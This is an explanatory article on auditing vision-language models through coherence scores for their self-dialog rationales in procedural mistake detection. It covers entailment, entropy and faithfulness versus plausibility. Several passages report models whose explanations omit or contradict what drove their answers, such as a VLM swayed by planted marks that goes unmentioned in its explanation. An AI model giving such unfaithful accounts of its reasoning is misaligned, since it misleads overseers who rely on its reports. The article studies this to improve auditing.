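# Coherence of self-generated questions and rationales as an audit signal for vision-language models

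## What is audited, and what the audit is meant to show

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. A user can show it a photograph and ask for a decision about what the photograph shows, along with reasons. A rationale is the text a model gives to support a decision, whether it writes that text before or after deciding. Researchers have begun to score rationales automatically, partly in the hope that auditors can learn something from the scores about how the model reasons.

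Researchers have tried this on procedural mistake detection, the task of judging from an image or video whether a person has carried out an instruction correctly. For example, a VLM might receive the recipe step "In a bowl, add the cut cherry tomatoes" and a photograph of the kitchen, and have to decide whether the cook has done it. In *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection* (Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues, 2025), the VLM first generates a yes-no question, such as "Are there tomatoes in the bowl?", and answers it from the photograph. It may repeat this a few times before deciding. These questions and answers form a rationale called a self-dialog.

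Storks and colleagues score questions for relevance and informativeness, which they group under the term coherence. Relevance is high when a "Yes" and a "No" would point to different verdicts. Informativeness is high when the answers leave little doubt about the verdict. In their examples, "Is the bowl blue?" has no bearing on the recipe step. "Are there tomatoes in the bowl?" is relevant, but a "Yes" leaves the matter open because more tomatoes may be on the cutting board. Also asking "Are there any cherry tomatoes outside of the bowl?" would come close to settling it. The team lists "the ability to audit VLMs' reasoning behaviors" among the scores' advantages. VLMs often get this task wrong, so a person relying on one needs some basis for deciding whether to act on its verdict.

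### Entailment and entropy

Both scores depend on an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. This is a language model trained to estimate whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* (Storks and Chai, 2021) gives an example from a telephone conversation. A speaker says that she has a cast on her leg because she resumed an aerobics class, and then that she ripped the ligaments in her right ankle. The hypothesis is that she ripped the ligaments at aerobics class. The exchange entails this, but would not if either remark were missing. "Implies" here means that a sensible reader would conclude the hypothesis from the premise, not that it follows by formal logic.

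For the tomatoes, the premise is the self-dialog rewritten as statements ("There are tomatoes in the bowl"), and the hypothesis states that the cook has successfully carried out the step. The entailment model returns a success probability between 0 and 1. It never receives the photograph, so if the VLM answers "Yes, there are tomatoes in it" about an empty bowl, the entailment model treats that false statement as true. It can also draw the wrong conclusion from a true statement, and Storks and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the objectivity of their scores.

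To turn a probability into a measure of certainty, they use binary entropy. An outcome of probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so that a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and a near-certain event carries almost none. Binary entropy is the average surprise over the two possible outcomes:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the success probability p is 0.5, both outcomes carry 1 bit, so the entropy H(0.5) is 1 bit. This is the maximum, and it means the evidence favors neither outcome. At p = 0.9, the likely outcome carries about 0.15 bits and the unlikely one about 3.32, so the weighted average is H(0.9) = 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits. At p = 0 or p = 1, the entropy is zero. Informativeness is one minus the entropy, so it is 0 bits at p = 0.5 and about 0.53 bits at p = 0.9.

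The curve is flat in the middle, so moving the success probability from 0.5 to 0.6 removes only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty. It is also symmetric, so H(0.1) equals H(0.9). By this measure, a dialog that strongly suggests the cook has failed is as informative as one that strongly suggests success, regardless of which is true.

### Three readings of a high score

Suppose that a self-dialog about the tomatoes scores high on both measures and the VLM decides that the step is done. An auditor might take the scores to show any of these:

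- The text supports the decision. Someone who had only the questions and answers would reach the same verdict.
- The decision is probably right. The tomatoes really are in the bowl.
- The text reveals how the model decided. The VLM reached its verdict because of those questions and answers.

These claims are independent enough that evidence for one does little for the others.

Checking whether the text supports the decision requires only the text and the decision, not the photograph or the true label. A high score does not establish this support, because the questions and answers may point firmly towards one verdict while the VLM gives the other. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs what share of an object's pixels must have a colour for the object to count as that colour. GPT-5-mini set the threshold at 50%, described an apple as mostly white,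 and still answered "red". For objects with a strong customary colour, its answers contradicted its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases. The team found that VLMs could estimate the coloured share accurately, so misperception does not explain the contradictions.

The decision has to be checked against the true label, because a dialog made of false answers can support a false verdict. A model can also reach a correct verdict with a bad dialog. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar et al., 2020) describes a model that correctly answers that a banana is ripe enough to eat, but answers "green" when asked whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. When models correctly answered reasoning questions like the one about ripeness, they failed the corresponding question about what is visible 28.14% of the time. The gap also appears in text-only reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning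 Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark on which faulty traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics.

Showing that the text reveals how the model decided requires an intervention, because neither the text nor the label can show it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, propose changing a step that matters. If the model depends on its intermediate steps, the answer should then change in a predictable way. If the answer doesn't change, the steps are weak evidence about the computation behind it. They treat the soundness of the steps as a separate question, since a model may rely on the steps it wrote down even if those steps are wrong.

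An experiment in *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the readings can diverge. The researchers took 50 scenes in which the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B had correctly named the colour of a polygon, and added marks endorsing a wrong colour without changing the polygon. The model switched to the endorsed colour in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation did not mention the marks. In one of those 40, it reported a purple polygon as red. An explanation that reports seeing red supports the answer "red", but here the answer is wrong and the explanation omits the marks that changed it.

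### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard vocabulary for part of this comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often conflated the two, and gave an example of how this could cause harm. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation is the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, this may be the worst possible outcome.

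An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility alone is a system in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, produces the text. The text will sound like a human explanation, but nothing ties it to the first component's decision. An explanation could be faithful but implausible if a VLM had picked up an accidental pattern in its training photographs and called a recipe step done whenever the countertop was steel. The rationale "the countertop is steel, so the tomatoes are in the bowl" would then be faithful but unconvincing.

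*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it convincingly supports the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

Coherence scores, as they stand, measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The entailment model takes the place of a reader who has only the text. Storks and colleagues compared their scores with ratings from people who read the same questions and answers, and found a positive correlation. This is a sensible check, but it cannot show that the scores measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot see whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility too.

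A coherence score could predict accuracy, and so help users spot errors, without being evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as its "reasons". It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words, and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights are random by design and don't reflect how the system works.

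It is reasonable to expect self-dialogs to do better than most rationales on this count. The VLM writes the questions and answers before it decides, and they are part of its input when it decides, so they can influence the verdict, which an explanation written afterwards cannot. But the photograph is also part of the input, and the VLM may reach its verdict from the image without using the dialog. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a method claimed to be interpretable by design needs the same tests as any other. They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful a kind of rationale is for a given model, task and range of inputs. Even that is hard to measure, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that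 researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Where the idea came from

Self-dialogs grew out of work on conversations about images. *Visual Dialog* (2016) introduced a task in which an AI agent converses with a person who asks questions about an image. In one of its examples, a visually impaired user asks whether a friend in a holiday photograph is at the beach. In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), both participants were AI agents, which learned to talk to each other through an image-guessing game.

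Meanwhile, researchers in visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image, were breaking hard questions into easier ones. Selvaraju and colleagues had crowdworkers write 238,000 sub-questions about what is visible. To test whether the sub-questions carried enough information, they showed other workers the sub-questions and their answers without the image. At least two workers out of three answered the main question correctly in 89.3% of cases, compared with 52% when they had neither image nor sub-questions. An entailment model now automatically makes the same judgement of whether the text alone is enough to decide the answer. Later systems also generated the sub-questions. In *Co-VQA* (2022), one component asks them one at a time and another answers them. *Instruction-tuned Self-Questioning Framework for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) uses VLMs for both roles.

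Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) introduced the entailment model to this line of work in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, which addresses VLMs that decline to answer too often. For example, a VLM asked how many colours of tile a floor has answers "two", correctly but with low confidence. Asked what the colours are, it answers "red and white" with high confidence, which entails "two". Their system has a language model pose follow-up questions, keeps the answers that are both confident and relevant, and gives the original answer if the entailment model assigns it a probability of 0.9 or more. Otherwise it abstains. In another example, the VLM guessed that the colours of a bus matched the British flag, but the follow-up answers showed that the bus was yellow and blue, so the system abstained.

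Srinivasan and colleagues also tested which of their two filters mattered, allowing an error rate of up to 20% on the questions answered. With the VLM BLIP2, lowering the minimum confidence for answers from 80% to 50% raised the error rate from 16.1% to 28.4%, while removing the relevance requirement left it at 16.1%. With a second VLM, removing the relevance requirement also left the error rate unchanged, but the system answered fewer of the questions it could have got right. Reliable answers therefore mattered much more than relevant questions for avoiding wrong decisions, and an entailment model without access to the image cannot identify which answers are reliable.

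### Other meanings of "coherence"

The literature uses "coherence" in several ways. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) studies prompts that contain worked examples with written-out reasoning, and calls that reasoning coherent when its steps are in the right order. The calculation "32 + 42 = 74" is incoherent if it appears before either 32 or 42 has been introduced. The paper uses "relevance" to mean that the reasoning uses material from the question. Lee and Hockenmaier similarly define coherence as each step having its preconditions met by earlier steps, and they describe the field's terminology as highly unstandardized. They note that "faithfulness" most often means logical consistency with the question and the previous steps, which is a property of the text and not of the model's internal process.

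Storks has also used the word "coherent" differently. Storks and Chai called a classifier's prediction coherent if it was correct and the classifier's judgments of every shorter stretch of the same text matched people's judgments. This standard requires human labels and is hard to meet. Their best model on the conversation task was right 78.5% of the time but coherent only 50.6% of the time.

Here, coherence means relevance and informativeness, as an entailment model computes them from the questions and answers. It does not include the order of the questions or their fluency. A fluent, orderly dialog with no contradictions should still score low if it establishes only that the bowl is blue and stands on a wooden table, because this does not indicate whether the tomatoes are in the bowl.

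## Getting a model to ask and answer its own questions

Storks and colleagues prompt the model separately for a question, an answer and a verdict in each turn of the self-dialog. Each prompt gives the model different information, which affects what an auditor can conclude from the text.

| Step | Instruction | Earlier questions and answers | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a question | Yes | Yes | No |
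| Answer it | No | No | Yes |
| Decide | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Questions written without the photograph

The question prompt contains the instruction and introduces a series of short yes-no questions about physical states and locations. The model then continues the text. Storks and colleagues use beam search, which extends several partial sentences in parallel, here eight, and keeps those to which the model assigns the highest probability. The best four become candidates. Every question must start with a form of "is", "does" or "has", end in a question mark and avoid the word "or". The team also bans "successfully", "completed" and a few similar words so that the model cannot just ask whether the cook has completed the step. The standard version picks the most probable candidate that does not repeat an earlier question, though the team also tried using coherence scores to make the selection.

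The models generate their questions without the photograph because, when given it, they often produced nonsense such as "Is is is is is?" The questions therefore show what a model associates with the task, but not what it detects in the photograph. When the task was to check whether someone had tightened a screw, LLaVA, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, generated questions about whether the person was wearing gloves, protective gear and a mask. An auditor can fairly conclude that LLaVA is poor at identifying how to check a screw, but not that it was attending to the person's hands.

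Beam search involves no randomness, so in the standard version the first question about a given instruction should be the same for every photograph. Later questions can depend on the photograph only through the previous answers, which are each a single word. If the tomatoes are in the bowl but still whole, the dialog will reveal this only if the model asks whether they are cut.

### Answers given without the dialog

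To answer, the model receives only the question and the photograph, not the recipe step. The system takes the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word and rescales them to add up to one. If the more likely word has a probability above 60%, the system writes it into the dialog. Otherwise it writes "Unsure". A "Yes" at 61% looks the same in the text as a "Yes" at 99%, so an auditor who cares about the difference has to save the probabilities.

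Storks and colleagues left the earlier dialog out of this step because the models answered worse with it. The drop was most noticeable when a dialog contained several similar questions. The model often started out unsure and gradually became confident in a wrong answer.

Leaving the dialog out also helps an auditor, because the model cannot adjust an answer to fit the previous ones. In one example, LLaVA answered "Yes" when asked whether a bottle of mustard was on the countertop, and "Yes" again when asked whether it was on the floor. If LLaVA had been given its first answer, it might have made the second consistent or repeated a mistake from the first. Because the two answers contradict each other, a reader can see that at least one needs checking.

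### The decision and the stopping rule

After each answer, the model receives the photograph and the whole dialog and predicts whether the person has completed the procedure. Its probability for "Yes" is the success likelihood, and its probability for "No" is the mistake likelihood. The system reports a mistake when the mistake likelihood passes a threshold. The team chose each model's threshold to maximize accuracy on 500 validation examples.

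These thresholds can be far from 0.5. For OpenAI's GPT-4o the threshold was 0.19, so the system would report a mistake even if GPT-4o put the chance of success at 75%. An auditor who finds that a dialog supports "success" while the recorded decision is "mistake" should therefore check whether the model contradicted its own dialog or the threshold reversed its answer.

The model can bypass the dialog because it has the photograph at this step. A stricter design would withhold the photograph here too. The model would then have to base its verdict on the dialog and its general expectations, but it couldn't detect a wrong answer in the dialog.

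The system removes each verdict from the dialog before the next question, so the model's input never includes its earlier decisions. The dialog ends after ten questions at most. It ends sooner if the success likelihood comes within a set distance of 0 or 1, or if it changes by less than a set amount in two consecutive turns. For standard LLaVA, the distance is 0.05 and the amount is 0.1. If the success likelihood went from 0.58 to 0.65 to 0.69, the changes would be 0.07 and 0.04, and the dialog would stop with success still fairly uncertain.

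Most dialogs are short, with LLaVA asking 3.25 questions on average and GPT-4o asking 1.84. A short dialog may have gathered incomplete evidence, because the stopping rule depends on the VLM's own certainty, which may come from the photograph. The team also chose the stopping settings partly for how relevant and informative the resulting dialogs were on the validation examples. The coherence scores therefore reflect both the model and its tuned settings, so a comparison between two models is partly a comparison of their tuning.

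### The test photographs

Storks and colleagues built their test data, Ego4D-PMD, from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. Ego4D includes a sentence describing each action, such as "Someone washes the lettuce", and timestamps for the states before and after it. The team turned each sentence into an instruction ("Wash the lettuce") and paired it with single frames.

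The frame from the end of the action serves as the success example. For an "incomplete" mistake, the team used the frame from before the action in the same clip. For the other mistakes, they used the end frame of a different clip showing the wrong action, the wrong object or both. If the instruction is to fold a cloth, these frames might show someone wringing a cloth, folding paper or opening a notepad. The team filtered out frames that were too dark and clips whose before and after frames looked almost the same.

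The experiments use 2,000 test examples, half of them successes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Among the 1,000 mistakes, 194 are incomplete actions, 108 show the wrong action, 344 the wrong object and 354 both. The object is wrong in about 70% of the mistakes, and a model can often catch these by asking whether the right object, such as the cloth, is there. Incomplete actions, like the half-finished tomatoes, have the right objects in view and make up less than a fifth of the mistakes. Someone auditing a kitchen assistant would probably care most about these and should look at them separately.

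The task is hard for people too. Three annotators judged each of 100 test examples, and their majority verdict matched the label in 72.0% of cases. Agreement among the annotators was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.572, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators were team members (excluding the first author) and their peers. With only 100 examples, the 72.0% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so it is a rough reference point, not an upper limit on accuracy.

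The labels come from the time stamps, so a single frame may not show the success or mistake it is labeled with. When a careful dialog points to "mistake" and the label is "success", the dialog may accurately describe an ambiguous frame. An auditor should look at some of these cases before counting them all as the model's errors.

### What the dialog costs

Storks and colleagues also had the models decide directly from the photograph and the instruction, without any questions. The following table compares this with the standard dialog for three of their four models. InstructBLIP and Llama 3.2 Vision are open models, as is LLaVA.

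| Model | Accuracy deciding directly | Accuracy with a self-dialog |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.2% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 64.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 55.4% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so InstructBLIP's gain could be noise. GPT-4o, the most accurate of these models, lost nearly 14 points, which is too large a drop to be noise and leaves it within 6 points of guessing. Choosing questions by coherence score, with extra candidates modelled on human-written ones, raised InstructBLIP and LLaVA above their direct accuracy, but Llama 3.2 Vision stayed below its own. The team did not try this on GPT-4o.

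Storks and colleagues caution that the two settings are not directly comparable, because a direct decision gives the user no reasons. That is a good reason to value the dialog, but it doesn't make the lost accuracy matter less. The changes they had to make to the procedure for GPT-4o are a better reason for caution. They could only ask it for yes-no questions, rather than force it to write them. They could see the probabilities of only the 20 most likely next words, and they skipped some examples because a content filter blocked them or the model returned nothing. These changes may account for some of the 14 points lost. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model might lose less accuracy or none.

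Still, the direction of the result fits other work on visual tasks. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that writing out reasoning before answering made little difference on perception tasks, or gave worse results than answering directly. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering lowered accuracy on all three of its visual datasets, for both families of models it tested. In video, *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) found that reasoning hurt performance on quick yes-no judgments, such as whether the scene changes, but improved it on harder tasks, such as counting movements. Most of Ego4D-PMD looks closer to the quick judgments.

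One possible explanation is that the model relies on a wrong intermediate step. *See, Think, Use* (2026) tested this by making VLMs draw a box around an object before answering a question about it. On photographs with the object removed, the models sometimes drew a box anyway. Whenever they did, they answered "yes", including in cases they got right when answering directly. A false "Yes" in a self-dialog could mislead a model in the same way, though Storks and colleagues did not isolate the cause of GPT-4o's drop.

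With LLaVA, the dialog took an average of 11.1 seconds per example, or 3.3 seconds per question. Selecting questions by coherence score raised the time per example to 30.5 seconds, and adding the extra candidates raised it to 61.3. A version trained to ask more relevant questions took 7.7 seconds because it asked fewer questions. Storks and colleagues consider a minute too slow for practical use, and expect a kitchen assistant to run the dialog once, at the end of a step. Speed matters less for an audit, where 2,000 examples would take about six hours at 11.1 seconds each, or about 34 hours at 61.3 seconds.

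### Whether an audit of the dialog covers direct decisions

Given these drawbacks, a company might well deploy the version that answers directly and offer an auditor self-dialogs from the same model. How much could the auditor learn about the deployed system from those dialogs?

For GPT-4o, the accuracies alone are a reason to worry. There are only two possible verdicts, so the two versions disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Since one is 69.2% accurate and the other 55.4%, they disagree on at least 13.8% of the examples. If they never made a mistake on the same example, they would disagree on 75.4%. An auditor should measure the actual rate of disagreement by running both versions on the same photographs before relying on the dialogs.

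Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, made a similar comparison. They asked two VLMs for a short rationale and an answer in one response, and changed only which came first. On easy questions about everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL gave the same answer in both orders 91.5% of the time. They also had it judge whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open, which is close to mistake detection. For sentences that the photograph contradicts, the two orders agreed only 58.1% of the time. On these sentences, putting the rationale first raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 52.1 to 79.2, but lowered LLaVA's from 75.6 to 62.4. The effect of writing the rationale first therefore can't be assumed to carry over from one model to another.

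Liang and colleagues treat agreement between the two orders as a sign of faithfulness, and large differences as a sign that the explanations don't causally affect the answers. This seems doubtful. If putting the rationale first changes the answer, then writing it probably affected the answer, as one would want. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text both times. In one of their own results, agreement means very little. When LLaVA had to match a caption to one of two images, it nearly always picked the first. When the second was correct, LLaVA was right 0.8% of the time, yet the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time.

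Agreement is more useful for the narrower purpose of estimating accuracy. If the dialog version and the direct version nearly always give the same verdict, an auditor can use the accuracy of one to estimate that of the other. Agreement does not validate the written reasoning, because a model may not need it to reach the same answer. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), a model trained to reason at length could answer 32.1% of 1,000 sampled questions correctly without writing any reasoning or description of the image. In one chart question from *Attention-guided Fine-tuning*, a small model was already highly confident of its answer before the reasoning began, while a larger one became confident gradually. This is only one example, but it shows that two models can produce similar-looking text even though they reach their answers at different points.

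An auditor may still learn something about a model's direct decisions from parts of its self-dialog. If LLaVA misses a trowel when asked about it, it may well miss the trowel when deciding directly, and strange questions suggest gaps in its knowledge of the task. The auditor can follow up on these leads in the direct version, but they do not show which objects or expectations that version's verdicts depend on.

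### Other ways to get a rationale

Chain-of-thought prompting is more common than self-dialog. It asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, so the text can influence the answer, as in a self-dialog. The model can also see the photograph while it writes, so it can mention something that no question would have covered, such as a second bowl behind the first. *See, Think, Use* gives some evidence that the order of evidence and answer can matter a lot. On pictures edited to differ from what a model would expect, the models' direct answers rarely followed the boxes they drew. When the models had to draw the box first, the answer followed it in most cases. Accuracy on the edited pictures then rose for one model but not for another, so an answer that follows the stated evidence more closely isn't necessarily more likely to be correct.

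The drawback of free text is that an auditor has to split it into separate claims before checking them, whereas a self-dialog already consists of small claims, each with a probability. Finding when the verdict changed also takes extra work. To find this, *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) interrupts the reasoning at chosen points and asks for an immediate answer. Storks and colleagues get the same information from the verdict after every question.

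Asking for an explanation after the answer has the advantage of not affecting the decision. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) first asks the model for only an answer, then shows it that answer and asks it to explain its reasoning. The stated purpose is to make sure that the rationale reflects the model's own line of thought. The procedure cannot ensure this, because the model wrote no reasoning before it answered and must then justify that answer whether or not it can reconstruct how it got there. It does ensure that the explanation is for the same decision a user would get by asking for only the answer, which makes it the right choice for an auditor who wants to know how convincing a deployed system's explanations are. For the harder questions of a university-level benchmark, the same paper has the model reason first, to help it answer.

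A single prompt can also ask for everything at once. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) uses one that requests step-by-step thinking, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. This takes little compute and works with models that do not reveal their probabilities. But a VLM writes its response from beginning to end, so the order of the parts still matters. If the answer comes before the reason, the model is explaining an answer it has already given, even though the user receives both together. Liang and colleagues show an example in which LLaVA, after training on explanations, answers that some orange airport vehicles are for "air traffic" and then gives the reason that they are passenger shuttles.

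In the same experiments, putting the reason first led to more responses that a program could not read, such as "None of the options provided" in place of a choice. Small models may not manage the format at all. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested three prompts that asked for an answer and a confidence score, each on five questions. With the best prompt for each model, Qwen2-VL gave five usable responses out of five and SmolVLM gave one.

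A single confidence score also doesn't show what the model is unsure about. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to describe the image, rate its confidence in the description, reason, rate its confidence in the reasoning, and only then answer. It combines the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one, so ratings of 0.9 for the reasoning and 0.3 for the description give 0.45. An auditor could then see whether the model is less sure of its description or its reasoning, provided that each rating measures what it is supposed to. A self-dialog gives some of this information without self-ratings, since the probability of each "Yes" or "No" measures how sure the model is about one visible fact.

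## Scoring relevance and informativeness

Storks and colleagues define relevance and informativeness as simple functions of the success probability, so errors in the entailment model's estimate of that probability carry over into both scores.

### From the dialog to a success probability

A language model first rewrites each question and answer as a statement. Its prompt contains ten examples, half answered "Yes" and half "No". For example, "Is the orange peeled?" answered "Yes" becomes "The orange is peeled", and "Are there any leaves outside of the basket?" answered "No" becomes "There are not any leaves outside of the basket." The statements together form the premise. The hypothesis is always "The procedure [instruction] has been successfully executed", with the original instruction inserted word for word.

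To save memory, Storks and colleagues use the language model inside the VLM under test to do the rewriting. Two VLMs could therefore ask the same questions, give the same answers and still get different scores. GPT-4o failed to rewrite 103 questions from the validation examples, so the team joined the question and the answer for those. An auditor who compares several VLMs should use one rewriting model for all of them and read a sample of the statements it produces.

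The entailment model is a version of BART, a language model from 2020, that was trained on MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. To build the collection, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, gave crowdworkers a line of text and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely correct given that line, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. These pairs are labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively, and the trained model returns a probability for each label.

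Storks and colleagues use only two of the three. If e is the probability of entailment and c the probability of contradiction, the success probability is

p = e / (e + c)

The model card for Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, the version they use, has the same shortcut in its sample code for sorting texts by topic, with the comment "we throw away 'neutral'". Dropping this label is riskier in an audit, because neutral marks evidence that doesn't settle the question. Suppose the model gives 95% to neutral, 4% to entailment and 1% to contradiction. The statements almost certainly don't settle whether the cook has succeeded, yet p is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. With 4.9% for entailment and 0.1% for contradiction, p would be 0.98 and informativeness 0.86 bits, close to the maximum. An auditor should therefore record the neutral probability next to every score.

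There is some evidence that such choices matter. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) tried several ways of combining the three probabilities into a single measure of social bias in language models, and found that the resulting measures were at best weakly correlated. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for self-dialogs, though it would take little work.

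### The two measures

Let T be the instruction, D the dialog so far, Q a new question and A its answer. The definitions are

Relevance(Q) = | p(T | D, Q: "No") − p(T | D, Q: "Yes") |

Informativeness(A) = 1 − H( p(T | D, Q: A) )

where H is binary entropy. Relevance does not depend on the VLM's answer to Q, because the calculation tries both. Informativeness uses the answer that the VLM gave, together with all the earlier ones.

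The following table applies the formulas to two possible opening questions about the cherry tomatoes. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Question | p after "Yes" | p after "No" | Relevance | Informativeness of "Yes" | Informativeness of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there tomatoes in the bowl? | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Is the bowl blue? | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

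A "No" to the tomato question is more informative than a "Yes" because it nearly rules out success. If the bowl has no tomatoes, the cook cannot have added any.

Both measures depend on what came earlier in the dialog. Suppose the VLM answers "Yes" to the tomato question and then asks, "Are there any cherry tomatoes outside of the bowl?" Suppose also that "No" would raise the success probability to 0.97 and "Yes" would lower it to 0.10. The question's relevance is then 0.87, and the informativeness of "No" is 0.81. If the answer is "No" and the VLM then asks whether the bowl is blue, the probability hardly changes, so relevance is close to zero. Informativeness stays at about 0.81 because it measures how certain the outcome is given the whole dialog so far, not how much the last answer added.

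Storks and colleagues guard against this when they use the scores to choose among candidate questions. They rank each candidate by a product:

Ranking score = Relevance(Q) × the larger of Informativeness("Yes") and Informativeness("No")

If asked first, the question about tomatoes scores 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58, and the question about the bowl's colour scores almost zero. The colour question would also score close to zero late in the dialog, because its relevance would still be tiny.

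The formula takes the more informative of the two answers because the VLM has not answered yet, which makes the score optimistic. "Is the bowl upside down?" could score well because a "Yes" would nearly rule out success, even though the answer will almost always be an unhelpful "No". With invented probabilities of success of 0.03 after "Yes" and 0.52 after "No", the question scores about 0.40. Weighting each answer by its likelihood would correct for this.

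The team wrote 60 questions for 20 instructions as examples for the VLMs, and these give a baseline for what sensible questions score. For "Peel the onion", they asked whether there was an onion in the image, whether its skin had been removed and whether it was peeled. Scored individually, the 60 questions had an average relevance of 0.53, and the more informative answer to each averaged 0.82 bits. Many of them check whether an object is present, and only a "No" to such a question is decisive. A question has a relevance near 1 only if either answer would be almost decisive, which in practice means that it nearly restates the task. "Has the cook completed the step?" would probably score near the top but give an auditor no information about the evidence. A very high average relevance is therefore not obviously a good sign.

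### Wrong answers and the true label

Suppose that the tomatoes are in the bowl but the VLM answers "No". The success probability is 0.04 and informativeness is 0.76, nearly three times the 0.28 that the correct answer would have scored. The wrong answer can score higher because the entailment model doesn't use the photograph, so detecting the error requires a score that does.

Storks and colleagues deal with this problem in their experiments by bringing in the true label. They count the entailment model's verdict as "success" if p is at least 0.5 and as "mistake" otherwise. Then

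Reference-adjusted informativeness = +Informativeness(A) if that verdict matches the true label

Reference-adjusted informativeness = −Informativeness(A) if it does not

In the example, the verdict is "mistake" and the label is "success", so the adjusted score is −0.76. The minus sign comes entirely from the label, so someone who had the dialog but not the label could not have determined the sign.

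A deployed kitchen assistant has no true label, so relevance and plain informativeness are the only two of these scores available. The adjusted score is useful for testing a system on labeled examples before deployment. The informativeness averages that the team reports for its models are adjusted, so they shouldn't be compared with plain scores from a deployed system or used to set an alarm threshold.

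Unlike plain informativeness, the adjusted score has correctness built into it. This matters when testing whether coherent dialogs go with accurate decisions, because a correlation between the adjusted score and accuracy is partly a result of the definition. Suppose a VLM asks one question per example, answers it at random and then makes whatever decision the entailment model would make from that answer. Its correct decisions would all have positive adjusted scores (or zero, if p were exactly 0.5), and its wrong ones would all have negative scores. The adjusted score would separate right from wrong decisions almost perfectly, although the answers had nothing to do with the photographs.

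The label is used to check the entailment model's prediction rather than the VLM's, so a misleading dialog gets a negative adjusted score even if the VLM overrides it and decides correctly.

### One score for a whole dialog

Storks and colleagues summarize a dialog by the mean relevance of its questions and the maximum adjusted informativeness of its answers. Using the mean discourages padding a dialog with irrelevant questions. If the VLM asks the two tomato questions, with relevances of 0.76 and 0.87, the mean is about 0.82. Adding the question about the bowl's colour lowers it to about 0.55.

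The calculation excludes "Unsure" answers from the premise for later questions and from the maximum, but the questions still count towards mean relevance. A VLM can therefore rephrase the same question and get full credit for relevance each time. In one of the team's examples, LLaVA repeatedly asked whether a bolt remover was in a lawn tractor and mostly answered "Unsure". The dialog scored high on relevance and close to zero on informativeness.

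More seriously, taking the maximum can hide a contradiction. For example, LLaVA's dialog about dropping a bottle of mustard on the countertop placed the bottle on both the countertop and the floor. The true label was "success" and LLaVA's decision was "mistake", but the dialog still scored high on both relevance and informativeness.

For example, with invented probabilities, suppose "Yes, the bottle is on the countertop" gives a success probability of 0.95 and an adjusted informativeness of 0.71. "Yes, the bottle is on the floor" then lowers the probability to 0.40, which changes the entailment model's verdict to "mistake" and gives an adjusted informativeness of −0.03. The maximum is still 0.71, the same as if the dialog had stopped after the first answer, even though someone who read the whole dialog would not know where the bottle was.

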